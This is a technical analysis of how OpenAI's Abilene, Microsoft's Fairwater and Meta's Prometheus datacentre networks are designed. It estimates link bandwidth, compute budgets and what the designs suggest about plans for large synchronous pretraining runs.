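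They start from a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, each with an 800-gigabit network card. A current switch has 64 ports at that speed, so three layers of switches can connect only 65,536 GPUs (64³/4), and a larger cluster needs a fourth layer or some compromise. The alternative is to split each card's connection into eight 100-gigabit lines and attach each line to a separate network, or plane. At 100 gigabits per port, the same switch has 512 ports, so two layers can connect 131,072 GPUs (512²/2). For full bandwidth, this layout needs two thirds of the optics and three fifths of the switches of a three-layer network.

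MRC makes the planes usable together by spreading the packets of each transfer over a hundred or more paths. Every packet carries its own memory address, so the receiving card can store it immediately even if it arrives out of order. When a path loses a packet, the sender stops using that path and resends the packet on another. This takes tens of microseconds, while a conventional network can need seconds or tens of seconds to find a new route.

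In a real pretraining job on 50,000 GPUs, a faulty transceiver repeatedly cut four links, and the job ran about 25% slower for a minute before it recovered. Before MRC, losing one link between a GPU's network card and its switch would have made the whole job fail, according to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026). During another pretraining job, on 75,000 GPUs, four switches in the second layer needed rebooting. When one of them stopped forwarding data, the network lost some 580,000 packets, but the job slowed only briefly.

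The design is good evidence of what OpenAI planned. OpenAI says the work began about two years before publication, roughly when Epoch AI estimates the GPT-4.5 run began. The result is close to the fault-tolerant network that Tootoonchian asked for. In a podcast transcribed in StationLM's *Why AI needs a new kind of supercomputer network* (2026), two OpenAI engineers explain that synchronous training forced them to design for the slowest transfer instead of the average one. Inference does not impose that requirement on a whole building.

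There were other reasons to want such a network, though. Araujo and colleagues chose full bandwidth between all GPUs "to simplify workload placement", since a job can then run on whichever machines are free. OpenAI adds that several jobs can share the cluster without slowing one another. Both benefits would matter to a company with hundreds of medium-sized jobs. Because the new layout is cheaper than the old one, more builders will choose it without planning a giant run. A network for 100,000 chips was therefore stronger evidence of such a plan in 2024, when xAI paid for a third layer of switches, than it will be once two layers are enough.

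### What OpenAI trained there

OpenAI wrote in April 2026 that it had trained GPT-5.5, then its newest model, at Abilene. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* describes it as the first model the company had completely retrained since GPT-4.5. If all of GPT-5.5's training took place at Abilene, the site was hosting a major pretraining run within months of opening.

However, "trained" could refer to pretraining, reinforcement learning or both. The sentence would still be true if OpenAI had pretrained the model on older chips elsewhere and used Abilene for the reinforcement learning.

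OpenAI says it rebooted four second-layer switches while training "a recent frontier model for ChatGPT and Codex". Araujo and colleagues report the same four reboots in their 75,000-GPU pretraining job. These are almost certainly the same run. It had about the computing power of 190,000 H100s, two to five times what Epoch AI assumes for GPT-4.5, so OpenAI had not given up on large pretraining after GPT-4.5.

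But the paper does not name the site, and OpenAI uses the same kind of network at Abilene and in Microsoft's Fairwater data centres. If the job ran at Abilene, it was too large for one building of 50,000 GPUs and needed both of the buildings open in early 2026. That would prove that the network works between buildings. The public evidence makes it plausible, but not certain, that the job ran there.

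Crusoe's plan for Abilene included inference as well as training, and Converge Digest reported that the first two buildings were already handling early work of both kinds in September 2025.

### The expansion that went to Microsoft

In September 2025 OpenAI and Oracle announced another 600 megawatts at Abilene, but by March 2026 they had dropped the plan. Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) attributes the decision to long negotiations over financing and to OpenAI's changing needs. Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of computing infrastructure, said the company would put the capacity at other sites in several states, according to Argus Media's *Stargate stall shows ERCOT's planning problem* (2026). TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* suggests that OpenAI wanted room for newer chips.

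Meta considered leasing the land, and three weeks later Microsoft took over the project. O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press that this will make Microsoft and OpenAI neighbours.

OpenAI's decision to forgo the expansion is weak evidence of a retreat from pretraining. The eight original buildings hold more than five times as many GPUs as the largest job OpenAI has described, so the next one hardly required more. Newer chips would also have been hard to combine with the old ones in a synchronous job, as xAI found in Memphis. The decision does suggest that OpenAI saw no great advantage in having its next 600 megawatts beside the first 1.2 gigawatts. If it had been determined to run one job on every chip it could get, it would probably have tried harder to get the adjacent land, although a disagreement over money could have ended the plan even if the engineers wanted it.

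Site plans are also an unreliable way to predict who will use a building. A late 2025 estimate of OpenAI's future training capacity that included the extra 600 megawatts would have been wrong by the following spring.

### How OpenAI divides its computing

Even a company that runs very large pretraining jobs may use little of its computing for them. Epoch AI has estimated how OpenAI divided its 2024 spending.

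| Use | Spending in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | about $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research | about $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Inference | $1.8 billion | 26% |

The totals come from press reports on documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter. The reports list $3 billion for "training" and another $1 billion for research computing, which OpenAI was writing off over several years. Epoch AI assumed a two-year write-off, so it counted $2 billion for research computing. A four-year write-off would make that $4 billion and lower the final runs' share of research and development (R&D) from 10% to 7%. The inference figure presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

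GPT-4.5 accounts for most of Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of the final runs. The middle of Epoch's ranges for chips, days and rental prices puts the GPT-4.5 run at about $400 million to $500 million. The run would have cost $130 million with every input at the low end and $1.2 billion with every input at the high end. Even in the high case, final runs would take only about a quarter of the R&D budget.

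Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, offer a better-documented comparison because they had to disclose their R&D computing costs when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared those costs with estimates for the models each company had released, and concluded that final training runs took about 23% of this spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai.

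These are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for larger shares of the actual computation. Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less efficiently because they involve more waiting, debugging and failed jobs. If OpenAI's experiments had been half as efficient as its final runs (a ratio chosen only for illustration), the final runs would have made up about 18% of R&D computation instead of 10%.

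According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's computing was split roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, so inference's share had grown considerably. OpenAI's capacity tripled that year to 1.9 gigawatts, or about 1.7 million H100 equivalents (range 1.25 to 2.2 million). It has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 spending. These estimates don't separate final runs from experiments, so nobody outside the company can say whether the 10% figure still holds.

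Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that the final training run for GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke the pattern of each version using more compute than the last. Developers used to use about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for the training that follows it. New reinforcement learning methods then made extra compute in the later stage so effective that a developer could match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI, under pressure from competitors, applied these methods to a smaller model because it lacked both the time and the compute to develop them on one as large as GPT-4.5.

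The tenfold saving is a rough number, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and depends on the test used to compare models. OpenAI probably spent more in total on developing GPT-5 than on developing GPT-4.5, since its R&D computing budget rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion.

Epoch AI also expected the pause to be short. By one estimate at the time, post-training budgets were growing tenfold every four months. At that pace, a budget that starts at 1% of pretraining matches it in eight months. After that, the gains that take little computing are gone, and a better model needs more computing overall. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5, and named Abilene among the sites that would make this possible. OpenAI does not publish how much computing its models take, so the release of GPT-6 has not shown whether the prediction was right, though the 75,000-GPU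 job is consistent with it.

### Why the largest job sets the design

It can make sense to build a cluster around final runs even if they take only a tenth of the R&D budget. The network has to serve all the chips a job needs at one time, however small the job's share of a year's computing.

By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's capacity grew from 103,000 to 386,000 H100 equivalents during 2024, averaging about 245,000. If GPT-4.5 was trained on 70,000 H100s for four months, the run occupied more than a quarter of that average capacity while it lasted, but used less than a tenth of the year's computing. If OpenAI had owned the same chips in separate clusters of 10,000, joined only by slow links, nearly all of its experiments and all of its inference could have gone on as before. But GPT-4.5 would have had to train on a single cluster, taking 28 months instead of four. Competitors would have released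 several generations of models in that time.

The same holds for Abilene on a larger scale. A 90-day pretraining job on 75,000 GPUs would use less than 5% of what the finished campus can compute in a year. The builder still has to install the network for such a job during construction, because adding a layer of switches and hundreds of thousands of optical links to a working cluster would be slow and expensive. For the rest of the year, the chips do other work and the network has spare capacity.

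So a small share for final runs is not evidence against a cluster sized for them, but it is not evidence for one either, because a campus built purely for inference and small experiments would also have a small share. The case that OpenAI wanted large pretraining at Abilene still has to rest on the network's design, the company's statements and the runs it has described.

Some of the experiments also need a large fabric. The GPT-4.5 team mentioned several "very large de-risking runs", which test a new method at scale before the company commits to it. Epoch AI's breakdown counts these as experiments, but they are synchronous pretraining like the final run. More of OpenAI's computing therefore benefits from a large fabric than the 7% in the table, though outsiders cannot estimate how much more.

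The largest job may also stop growing in proportion to the campuses. One participant in the GPT-4.5 discussion expected 10 million GPUs to work together one day on a single AI system, though not all parts of it would necessarily communicate with one another. If that happens, a campus's size will become a worse guide to the size of its largest synchronous job. At Abilene the two already differ by a factor of more than five, if the 75,000-GPU run is the largest OpenAI has attempted.

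## Microsoft's Fairwater sites and the network between them

OpenAI split GPT-4.5's training run across several data centres because Microsoft had no single cluster large enough for it. Microsoft's next generation of sites, called Fairwater, addresses this with a much larger cluster in each building and a dedicated long-distance optical network, the AI WAN, that joins buildings in different states. The first two sites are in Atlanta and in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, near Milwaukee. Microsoft has explained what the network is for, but it has not published the capacity of the link between the two sites, which determines what kind of job could span them.

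### Inside one building

Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, described the design in *Infinite scale*, a Microsoft post from November 2025. Each rack links up to 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs closely enough for tensor parallelism. An Ethernet network with two layers of switches connects the racks at 800 gigabits per second per GPU, so pipeline and data parallelism can run anywhere in the building. Guthrie wrote that this "flat" network can connect hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

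Outside estimates for a single building are a little lower. Ontiveros, Patel and Xie (2025), in *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed*, estimate more than 150,000 GB200s and about 300 megawatts. This is consistent with Microsoft's statement that a rack draws about 140 kilowatts, at which rate 300 megawatts would run about 154,000 GPUs. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* estimates 369 megawatts and 446,000 H100 equivalents, or about 180,000 Blackwell chips, for the first building in Wisconsin. "Hundreds of thousands" therefore probably describes what the network could hold, or several buildings together.

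The simplest version of the network that OpenAI and Microsoft designed together connects 131,072 GPUs with two layers of switches, so even 150,000 GPUs are too many for it. Araujo and colleagues mention that a builder can get around such limits by giving the upper layer less bandwidth or by building several separate networks, called rails. With one rail for each of the four GPUs in a server, two layers could connect about 524,000 GPUs, and traffic between rails would pass through the racks.

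Microsoft has not said which it chose, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said during a tour that the Atlanta building had about five million network connections. If Microsoft splits each GPU's connection into eight lines and keeps full bandwidth in the upper layer, each GPU accounts for 16 links, or 32 link ends. For 150,000 GPUs that makes 4.8 million ends, close to Nadella's figure. The match suggests that Microsoft paid for a full upper layer, which inference would not need, but it may be a coincidence, because Nadella did not say what he was counting.

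Microsoft says it gave the buildings two storeys to shorten the cables. Ontiveros and colleagues put one building's floor area at about 800,000 square feet. If that building were square, a second storey would shorten each side from about 270 metres to 190, and a cable running along two full sides would be 160 metres shorter, which saves 0.8 microseconds. Araujo and colleagues measured 6.5 microseconds for a tiny message between two machines in different parts of a similar network, so the second storey removes at most a small part of the delay. Guthrie also lists cost and reliability as benefits, and these may matter more because shorter-reach optics are much cheaper. A dense building for inference would bring some of the same savings, so the second storey is weaker evidence of pretraining plans than the network fabric is.

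### The petabit link in Atlanta

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recorded the tour of the Atlanta building in November 2025 for *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*. Guthrie told him that Fairwater 4, a second building under construction nearby, would join the same "one petabit network".

One petabit per second is less than 1% of the 120 petabits per second that 150,000 GPUs can send. Meta's 100,000-GPU design provides just over a third of full bandwidth between buildings. So the two Atlanta buildings will not behave like one flat fabric, and software that doesn't account for the boundary between them would run badly.

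The link is still fast enough for a single pretraining job. A model with 10 trillion parameters has a gradient of 160 terabits, which each building could send to the other in 0.16 seconds, or about 3% of a five-second step. The engineers could also put some layers in one building and the rest in the other. If a batch contains 60 million tokens and the model passes 16,000 numbers per token from one layer to the next, the activations would come to about 15 terabits per step in each direction, a tenth of the size of the gradient.

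Nadella seemed to have both arrangements in mind. He said that visitors could see "the model parallelism and the data parallelism" in the campus layout, and that the AI WAN would then connect the campus to Wisconsin. If so, one copy of a model might span the two Atlanta buildings, while the long link would carry only gradients exchanged between copies. But he was talking casually on a noisy tour, and no technical document confirms this plan.

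### How fast the link to Wisconsin is

Atlanta and Mount Pleasant are roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometres) apart, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*. Nvidia has trained over a similar distance with little loss, so the link's capacity matters far more than its length.

Microsoft publicises the length of its new fibre, 120,000 miles, rather than its capacity. Telecom companies usually count each strand separately, so a 700-mile cable with 100 strands counts as 70,000 fibre miles. If Microsoft had laid all 120,000 miles directly between Atlanta and Wisconsin, the route would have about 85 pairs of strands. Patel and colleagues reported in 2024 that typical deployments aim for 20 to 60 terabits per second on each pair, which would give the route between 1.7 and 5.1 petabits per second. But Microsoft spread the fibre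 across the United States, so this route might have received only a few pairs. According to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the AI WAN also uses cables that the company acquired years ago, and it is unclear whether the 120,000 miles include them.

Microsoft has disclosed capacity only for its cloud network as a whole. In a post on its networking products from around the same time, it listed more than 4 petabits per second for its wide-area network and 18 petabits per second for the network overall, without explaining the difference. The network has more than 500,000 miles of fibre and serves dozens of regions, so a single route presumably has only a small part of that capacity. Unless Microsoft counts the AI WAN separately, the link to Wisconsin had a capacity of less than 4 petabits per second in late 2025.

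The best available estimate comes from Ontiveros and colleagues, who wrote that Microsoft had planned to connect its major AI regions at over 300 terabits per second, with room to grow beyond 10 petabits per second. They do not explain how they know this or state clearly that it applies to each link. In 2024, Patel and colleagues, at the same research firm, considered 1 petabit per second between regions a reasonable assumption.

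The table shows the largest model whose gradients two sites could exchange at each of these speeds. It assumes 2 bytes per parameter and a link with the same capacity in both directions. It also assumes that the exchange, including 11 milliseconds for the signal's round trip, takes no more than 5% of the computing time.

| Capacity of the link | Largest model with 5-second steps | Largest model with 20-second steps |
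|---|---|---|
| 300 terabits per second | 4.5 trillion parameters | 19 trillion |
| 1 petabit per second | 15 trillion | 62 trillion |
| 10 petabits per second | 150 trillion | 620 trillion |

If the link really carries 300 terabits per second, it could support ordinary synchronous pretraining of a model with several trillion parameters, about the size of today's largest. Microsoft says the network should support training models with "hundreds of trillions" of parameters, which on these assumptions would take close to the full 10 petabits. But if software could spread the exchange between sites over half of a 20-second step while the chips kept computing, 300 terabits per second would be enough for almost 190 trillion parameters.

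Other uses would work with a much slower link. Scaling up Moonshot AI's figures, I estimate that all 150,000 GPUs in a building would send out about 27 terabits per second if they only processed prompts for another site. Sending new weights to rollout machines takes even less bandwidth. Even copying an exabyte of stored data would take only about seven hours at 300 terabits per second and three days at a tenth of that speed, and few operators would pay much to save that time.

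A link of 300 terabits per second therefore suggests synchronous training across sites, but it is also cheap compared with the data centres it connects. It needs about 750 transceivers, which would cost $75 million even at $100,000 each, ten times the price assumed earlier for long-distance models. That is about half a percent of the $14 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the first Wisconsin building. So if Microsoft has installed such a link, it wanted to be able to train across the two sites, but it may not have had a particular run in mind.

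### No backup power for the Atlanta chips

Most data centres have batteries that take over the moment the grid fails and diesel generators that start soon afterwards. Guthrie wrote that the GPUs at the Atlanta site have no on-site generation, battery backup or duplicate power feeds. Microsoft chose the location for its reliable grid power, which the company expects to be available 99.99% of the time for the usual price of 99.9% availability. Leaving out the backup equipment saves money and lets the site open sooner.

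At 99.99% availability, the power is off for about 53 minutes a year. Suppose this time is split across four outages, a training job saves its state every 30 minutes, and restarting it takes an hour. Each outage then wipes out 15 minutes of work on average. The total loss is about six hours a year, or 0.07% of the chips' time. At 99.9%, it would be about 14 hours, or 0.16%. Large training jobs lose much more time than that to faulty chips and network links, and developers already have software for restarting from a saved state.

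Unlike a chip failure, a power failure can shut down every chip in the building at once. Google's method of recovering from a healthy copy of the model state in another chip's memory would then fail, so the job needs a recent copy on storage that survives the outage. A job that also ran in Wisconsin would have another copy there.

An outage is more serious for live service because it interrupts every user whose request is being processed in the building. The operator can send those users elsewhere only if other sites have spare capacity. If one of ten equal sites fails, each of the others must take on 11% more work. Microsoft runs more than 400 data centres and could spread some of the load, though few of them have nearly as many GPUs as a Fairwater building. A smaller company that served all its users from one building would have much stronger reasons to buy generators.

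The lack of backup power therefore suits training better than inference, but it is only modest evidence of what Microsoft planned. Microsoft's stated reasons would appeal to any owner with a reliable grid connection and many other sites. Such an owner would lose revenue if its chips sat idle for months waiting for generators, whatever it planned to use them for.

The evidence from Wisconsin is less clear. Satellite images that Epoch AI examined show backup generators beside the first building in September 2025, and Ontiveros and colleagues mention diesel generators as part of the Fairwater design. This doesn't contradict Guthrie, who was writing only about the GPUs in Atlanta. Each Fairwater site has a separate 48-megawatt building for storage and ordinary processors, which would need backup to protect saved states. A large diesel generator supplies roughly 3 megawatts, so that building would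 need about 16, and 300 megawatts of GPUs would need about 100 more. An observer could therefore better judge whether the GPUs have backup by counting the generators than by noting that some exist.

Equipment for smoothing the site's power draw is better evidence of synchronous training. In a synchronous job, all chips compute and pause together, so a whole building's power draw can swing sharply within seconds. Araujo and colleagues report that they have to start large training jobs slowly to avoid destabilising the grid. Microsoft developed three remedies with its partners: software that gives the chips extra work when activity drops, limits that the GPUs enforce on their own power use, and on-site energy storage. The power demands of thousands of independent user requests largely average out, so a building meant only for inference would need these measures less.

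### What Microsoft said the sites were for

Microsoft's managers have described Fairwater's purpose several times, with different emphases. The statements in the table come from Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter*, which announced the Wisconsin site, from Patel's interview, and from the two posts that introduced the Atlanta site.

| Date | Speaker | Statement |
|---|---|---|
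| September 2025 | Guthrie | Wisconsin is one cluster for training and inference, on which hundreds of thousands of chips can train a single model |
| November 2025 | Guthrie, on the tour | The Atlanta building has ten times the capacity used to train GPT-5 |
| November 2025 | Alistair Speirs, a manager for cloud infrastructure | A network of sites supports one job |
| November 2025 | Mark Russinovich, technology chief of the cloud business | The largest models now need several data centres, so training has to work across regions |
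| November 2025 | Nadella, on the tour | The goal is to combine sites for a large training job, but they will also generate data and serve users |
| November 2025 | Guthrie, in *Infinite scale* | The design suits the training of frontier models and is also "built with fungibility in mind" |

Guthrie's comparison with GPT-5 is plausible. A building with 150,000 GB200s has about the computing power of 375,000 H100s. If that is ten times what GPT-5 was trained on, GPT-5 used the equivalent of about 37,500 H100s. This is slightly below the range that Epoch AI assumes for GPT-4.5, which it believes used more computing than GPT-5. But Guthrie was comparing capacity, and an owner can use ten times the capacity for one job ten times as large or for ten jobs of the old size, and only the single large job needs the whole fabric.

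Speirs made the strongest claim. He said, in the present tense, that the "superfactory" was running one complex job across millions of pieces of hardware, with several sites supporting it. At the time, Atlanta had been operating for about a month and Wisconsin would not start up for another five months, so Speirs cannot have been describing a job that ran at both Fairwater sites, though Atlanta may have been working with older Microsoft clusters. His statement is evidence of what Microsoft designed the network to do.

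Russinovich said that nobody had yet reached the scale at which training across regions becomes a problem. Google had trained Gemini in several data centres two years earlier, although it did not say how far apart they were. *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that Microsoft spread its sites out because of the availability of land and power, which fits Epoch AI's view of why companies divide training jobs. The distance between the sites is therefore not evidence that Microsoft preferred separate clusters.

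Nadella's answer is the most informative because Patel asked him directly whether Microsoft was betting on a huge model that would take two whole regions to train. Nadella confirmed the goal of combining sites but did not mention such a model, and said the sites would not serve "only for one workload forever". He also warned against building everything to one specification, since the next generation of chips would need different power and cooling.

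These statements are compatible, because a builder can design a site for its most demanding use and still expect it to do other work most of the time. The differences in emphasis may partly reflect the audience. Microsoft sells cloud capacity, and customers who read *Infinite scale* are more likely to need flexible capacity than a machine for one very large job.

The emphasis may also have shifted because Microsoft's position had changed. According to Epoch AI, workers began clearing the Wisconsin land in July 2023. Ontiveros and colleagues believe that Microsoft planned to build OpenAI's $100 billion Stargate cluster there, before the project went to Oracle and Abilene. They attribute the move partly to Microsoft's slow construction and partly to its reluctance to depend on one customer for almost half of its cloud revenue. When Microsoft settled on the design, it could expect to host OpenAI's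 largest pretraining runs for years. By November 2025 it could no longer expect this, so it had more reason to stress the buildings' other uses.

### How fungible capacity works

Fungible capacity is computing capacity that its owner can switch between pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference. Microsoft presents this as a central feature of Fairwater. Guthrie points out that training itself now involves several kinds of job, including pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation, each with different needs. He wants the AI WAN to let Microsoft run these jobs wherever chips are free, so that fewer chips sit idle.

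Moving capacity from pretraining to serving users is much easier than the reverse. A cluster with a full fabric can serve users at once, whereas a cluster without one needs new switches and optics before it can run a large synchronous job. A company that wants to switch capacity between uses, including pretraining, must therefore build for pretraining from the start. Even though Microsoft describes its capacity as flexible, the network makes it likely that the company wanted to be able to run large pretraining jobs. How often it expects to run them remains unclear.

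Owners also have reason to want this flexibility because chips remain useful after developers stop training their largest models on them. Large cloud companies write off their servers over five to six years, but developers prefer to train their largest models on the newest chips, and Nvidia releases a new generation every year or two. Ontiveros and colleagues note that customers could still rent V100s eight years after their 2017 release. They estimate that once an owner has paid for an H100, running it costs only 30 to 40 cents an hour, so it is worth keeping as long as someone will pay more than that and no newer chip needs the space or power. A Fairwater building that spent its first two years on pretraining and the next four on inference would spend two thirds of its working life on inference, even though Microsoft designed it for pretraining.

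A remote location is no great obstacle to using a site for inference later. Users of chatbots and coding agents often wait seconds or minutes for a result, so a few extra milliseconds of network delay make no difference. Some business customers are harder to serve from Wisconsin or Atlanta, because the law or their own rules require them to keep data in a particular country or close to their other systems.

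Different generations of chips are hard to combine in one synchronous pretraining job, as xAI found in Memphis. So although *Infinite scale* describes the AI WAN as connecting "different generations of supercomputers", links from Fairwater to Microsoft's older clusters in Arizona or Iowa are more likely to carry rollouts, synthetic data and saved models than gradients. Atlanta and Wisconsin are better suited to running a single job together, because they share one design and the same generation of chips.

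Data Center Frontier describes a more conventional arrangement in which pretraining stays at one site and reinforcement learning, evaluation and data generation go wherever there is room. That would be a sensible default, because pretraining benefits most from avoiding the long link between sites. But the magazine wrote the article partly with an AI model and does not attribute this arrangement to anyone at Microsoft, and Nadella told Patel that Microsoft could run one training job across all the sites combined. The article's account is therefore better treated as a reasonable guess about everyday use.

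### After the Wisconsin site opened

Microsoft began starting up equipment in Wisconsin in April 2026 and declared the first facility fully operational on 23 June. In the announcement (Microsoft, 2026), the company's president, Brad Smith, called it the world's most powerful supercomputer. By Epoch AI's estimates, Abilene's four working buildings already had more computing power in total, so the claim can be true only if each building there counts as a separate supercomputer. Microsoft doesn't name any user of the facility or any model trained there in the announcement.

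The plans for the rest of the Wisconsin site have changed. Ontiveros and colleagues described a design with two buildings of more than 600 megawatts each. By May 2026, according to Epoch AI, workers had regraded the land for nine buildings instead. Epoch AI's projections imply about 170 megawatts for each of these, less than half as much as the first building, although newer chips would give each about the same computing power as the first. For giant training jobs, the links between the buildings will matter more than their size, so the smaller buildings alone do not show that Microsoft is retreating from such jobs. Microsoft has not described those links. The timetable is also uncertain. Microsoft expects to complete its second facility in 2028, whereas Epoch AI had projected that the second building would open in February 2027.

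Microsoft has said that the Fairwater network supports OpenAI, its own AI Superintelligence Team and its Copilot products, which mainly need inference. Ontiveros and colleagues reported in 2025 that Microsoft had dedicated the Wisconsin facility entirely to OpenAI and that the Atlanta site was also for OpenAI, but Epoch AI lists both OpenAI and Microsoft as likely users in Wisconsin. Microsoft's own pretraining has been small by comparison. Its MAI-1 model used 15,000 H100s, equivalent to about 4% of the GPUs in one Fairwater building, though Ontiveros and colleagues expected its successor to be much larger.

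In May 2026 OpenAI listed the Fairwater supercomputers among the systems on which it trains frontier models. It said it had trained several models with the network protocol used there, but did not say whether any of them were trained at a Fairwater site. The 75,000-GPU pretraining job that Araujo and colleagues describe could have run in Atlanta, where it would have filled only half of one building. It probably did not run at the Wisconsin site, which started up only weeks before they published their paper.

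There is no public evidence that any training run has spanned Atlanta and Wisconsin, and neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has published a test of the link between them. Araujo and colleagues mention in a single sentence that they use an extension of their addressing scheme to forward data between clusters. This shows that the software can send data beyond one cluster, but they report no results and do not say how far apart the clusters are.

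Such a run may have happened unannounced, since developers now disclose little about how they train. But OpenAI may not have needed such a run yet. A single Fairwater building could hold two jobs the size of the largest it has described. A job too large for one building could expand into Fairwater 4 over the petabit link once that building is ready. Only a job of more than about 300,000 GPUs would then have to use the AI WAN, unless other work was already using too many of the chips in Atlanta.

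## Meta's Prometheus and Amazon's Rainier: many buildings joined into one cluster

Meta's Prometheus cluster is in New Albany, Ohio, and Amazon built its Rainier cluster in Indiana for Anthropic. Both have much less computing power in each building than Microsoft's Fairwater, so a training job the size of OpenAI's largest would have to run across more than one building. Meta has published figures for the network between its buildings and named a model it pretrained at Prometheus, but there is less evidence about Rainier.

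### Buildings, tents and rented halls

Meta had already made one large cluster out of ordinary data centres. According to Meta's (2025) history of its infrastructure, its two largest clusters in 2023 had 24,000 H100s each, and each used all the power of one building. To build a larger cluster, the company emptied five working data centres and within months turned them into a cluster of 129,000 H100s. Nobody could have foreseen this from the floor plans, because Meta had designed the buildings for web traffic.

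Prometheus likewise joins several traditional buildings, a row of weatherproof tents and rented space in neighbouring data centres into one cluster. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) tracks the construction using satellite images, permits and infrared drone video that shows which tents give off heat. It counts six working buildings with 368 megawatts of computing equipment in January 2026. By the end of August, four tents were also working, which brought the total to 471 megawatts and 536,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI expects the site to pass 1 gigawatt in 2028.

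At 140 kilowatts per rack, 471 megawatts could run up to 240,000 Blackwell GPUs. This is consistent with Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026). *Inside Prometheus* refers to "hundreds of thousands" of GPUs and projects roughly a million at full scale. But at the same power per rack, 1 gigawatt would run only about 510,000, so Meta must either plan to go well beyond a gigawatt or count GPUs differently.

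### From a chip to another building

Meta calls the layer of switches that joins its buildings backend aggregation (BAG). Meta (2026) describes it in a post from February. Data from a GPU in one building reaches a GPU in another as follows:

1. The GPU passes the data to its network cards, which can send 800 gigabits per second to a switch serving the rack.
2. The rack switch sends it up through the building's own fabric.
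3. At the top of that fabric, a spine switch or a group of edge switches hands it to a BAG switch.
4. The BAG switch forwards it to the other building. If that building is in another region, the data first crosses to a second BAG switch there.
5. The data then travels down through the second building's fabric to the receiving rack and GPU.

Meta uses "region" to mean a group of buildings, usually five or more, in one location, so two of its regions can be much closer together than two of Google's cloud regions.

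The second step depends on which of two network designs, or fabrics, a building uses. In a scheduled fabric, data waits at the first switch until the receiving side has room. Meta (2025) reported at an industry summit that this design can connect up to 18,432 chips at full speed, enough for an entire building. The other design sends data immediately and steers it around congestion, using switches that are fast but have little memory. Meta developed it for its largest clusters, including Prometheus.

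Long cables are a problem for switches with little memory, as SpaceX may have found in Memphis. Meta therefore keeps the cables from the building fabrics to the BAG switches short, and puts much more memory in the BAG switches, which handle the long cables.

The capacity between two regions is 16 to 48 petabits per second. The upper end is 48 times the capacity of the link planned between the two Fairwater buildings in Atlanta. The lower end is 250 times the capacity needed to exchange gradients when training a trillion-parameter model with 5-second steps.

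The equipment for such a link depends on its length. In a post on its long-distance network, Meta (2025) lists one kind of optics for distances up to 3 kilometres, another for up to 10 kilometres, and a third for longer distances. The third kind puts 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second on each pair of fibres, so carrying 16 petabits per second takes about 310 pairs. The shorter-reach kinds would need 64 times as many. Amplifiers along the route become necessary beyond 150 kilometres, and the first links did not need them.

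The same post contains the best evidence of what the links are for. One connection between two AI sites has twice the capacity of the global backbone that Meta spent ten years building, which carried the traffic between data centres for Facebook, Instagram and everything else. Those services therefore cannot explain the new links, whereas Google's older services could explain fast links between its sites. Meta says it built the new links because its GPU clusters had outgrown their campuses, and that it looked for new sites nearby because delay was hurting the clusters' performance.

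Outside analysts interpreted the site correctly before Meta explained it. In mid-2025, SemiAnalysis called Prometheus a training cluster and said it believed Meta was joining all the sites on one network, using large modular switches with Broadcom chips. Meta's February post describes modular switches built around a Broadcom chip.

### What the oversubscription ratio reveals

A network is oversubscribed where the chips below a layer of switches can send more data than the links above it can carry. The oversubscription ratio is the first amount divided by the second. At 1:1, every chip in a building could send data to other buildings at full speed at the same time. At Meta, the ratio between a building's fabric and the BAG layer is typically about 4.5:1, and 4.98:1 in one published example, so if all the chips sent data out of the building at once, each would get a little over a fifth of its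 full speed.

The ratio a job can tolerate depends on what the builder wants to send between buildings. The table assumes five buildings of 18,432 GPUs, with each GPU having 800 gigabits per second of bandwidth. In the two gradient rows, the GPUs train 16 copies of a model with 2 trillion parameters, and each exchange may take 5% of a 5-second step. The last row scales up Moonshot AI's figures for prefill.

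| Traffic between buildings | Capacity out of each building | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Every chip sends at full speed | 14.7 petabits per second | 1:1 |
| Meta's typical design | 3.3 petabits per second | 4.5:1 |
| Gradients, if every transfer leaves the building | 770 terabits per second | 19:1 |
| Gradients, if each ring of copies leaves each building only once | 240 terabits per second | 61:1 |
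| Inference, if all chips read prompts for other buildings | about 3 terabits per second | over 4,000:1 |

A builder that expected to do only inference would not need links between buildings with a ratio near 4.5:1. The gradient exchange does not explain that much capacity either, since Meta's links have 4 to 14 times what data parallelism needs in this example. Meta did not pay for 1:1, though, so it does not expect software to treat the buildings as one flat network, as software can within a Fairwater building.

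Meta probably wanted to send more than gradients between buildings. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* reports that Meta lowered the ratio between zones of its Llama 4 network from 7:1 to 2.8:1 to support several kinds of parallelism at larger scale. Pipeline traffic in that network could cross from one zone to another. Li and colleagues later found that for some sparse models it is better to put different layers in different buildings. The heaviest traffic in such models runs between their sub-networks, which exchange data for every token at every sparse layer. A company that wanted to be able to spread these sub-networks over two buildings would need a low ratio.

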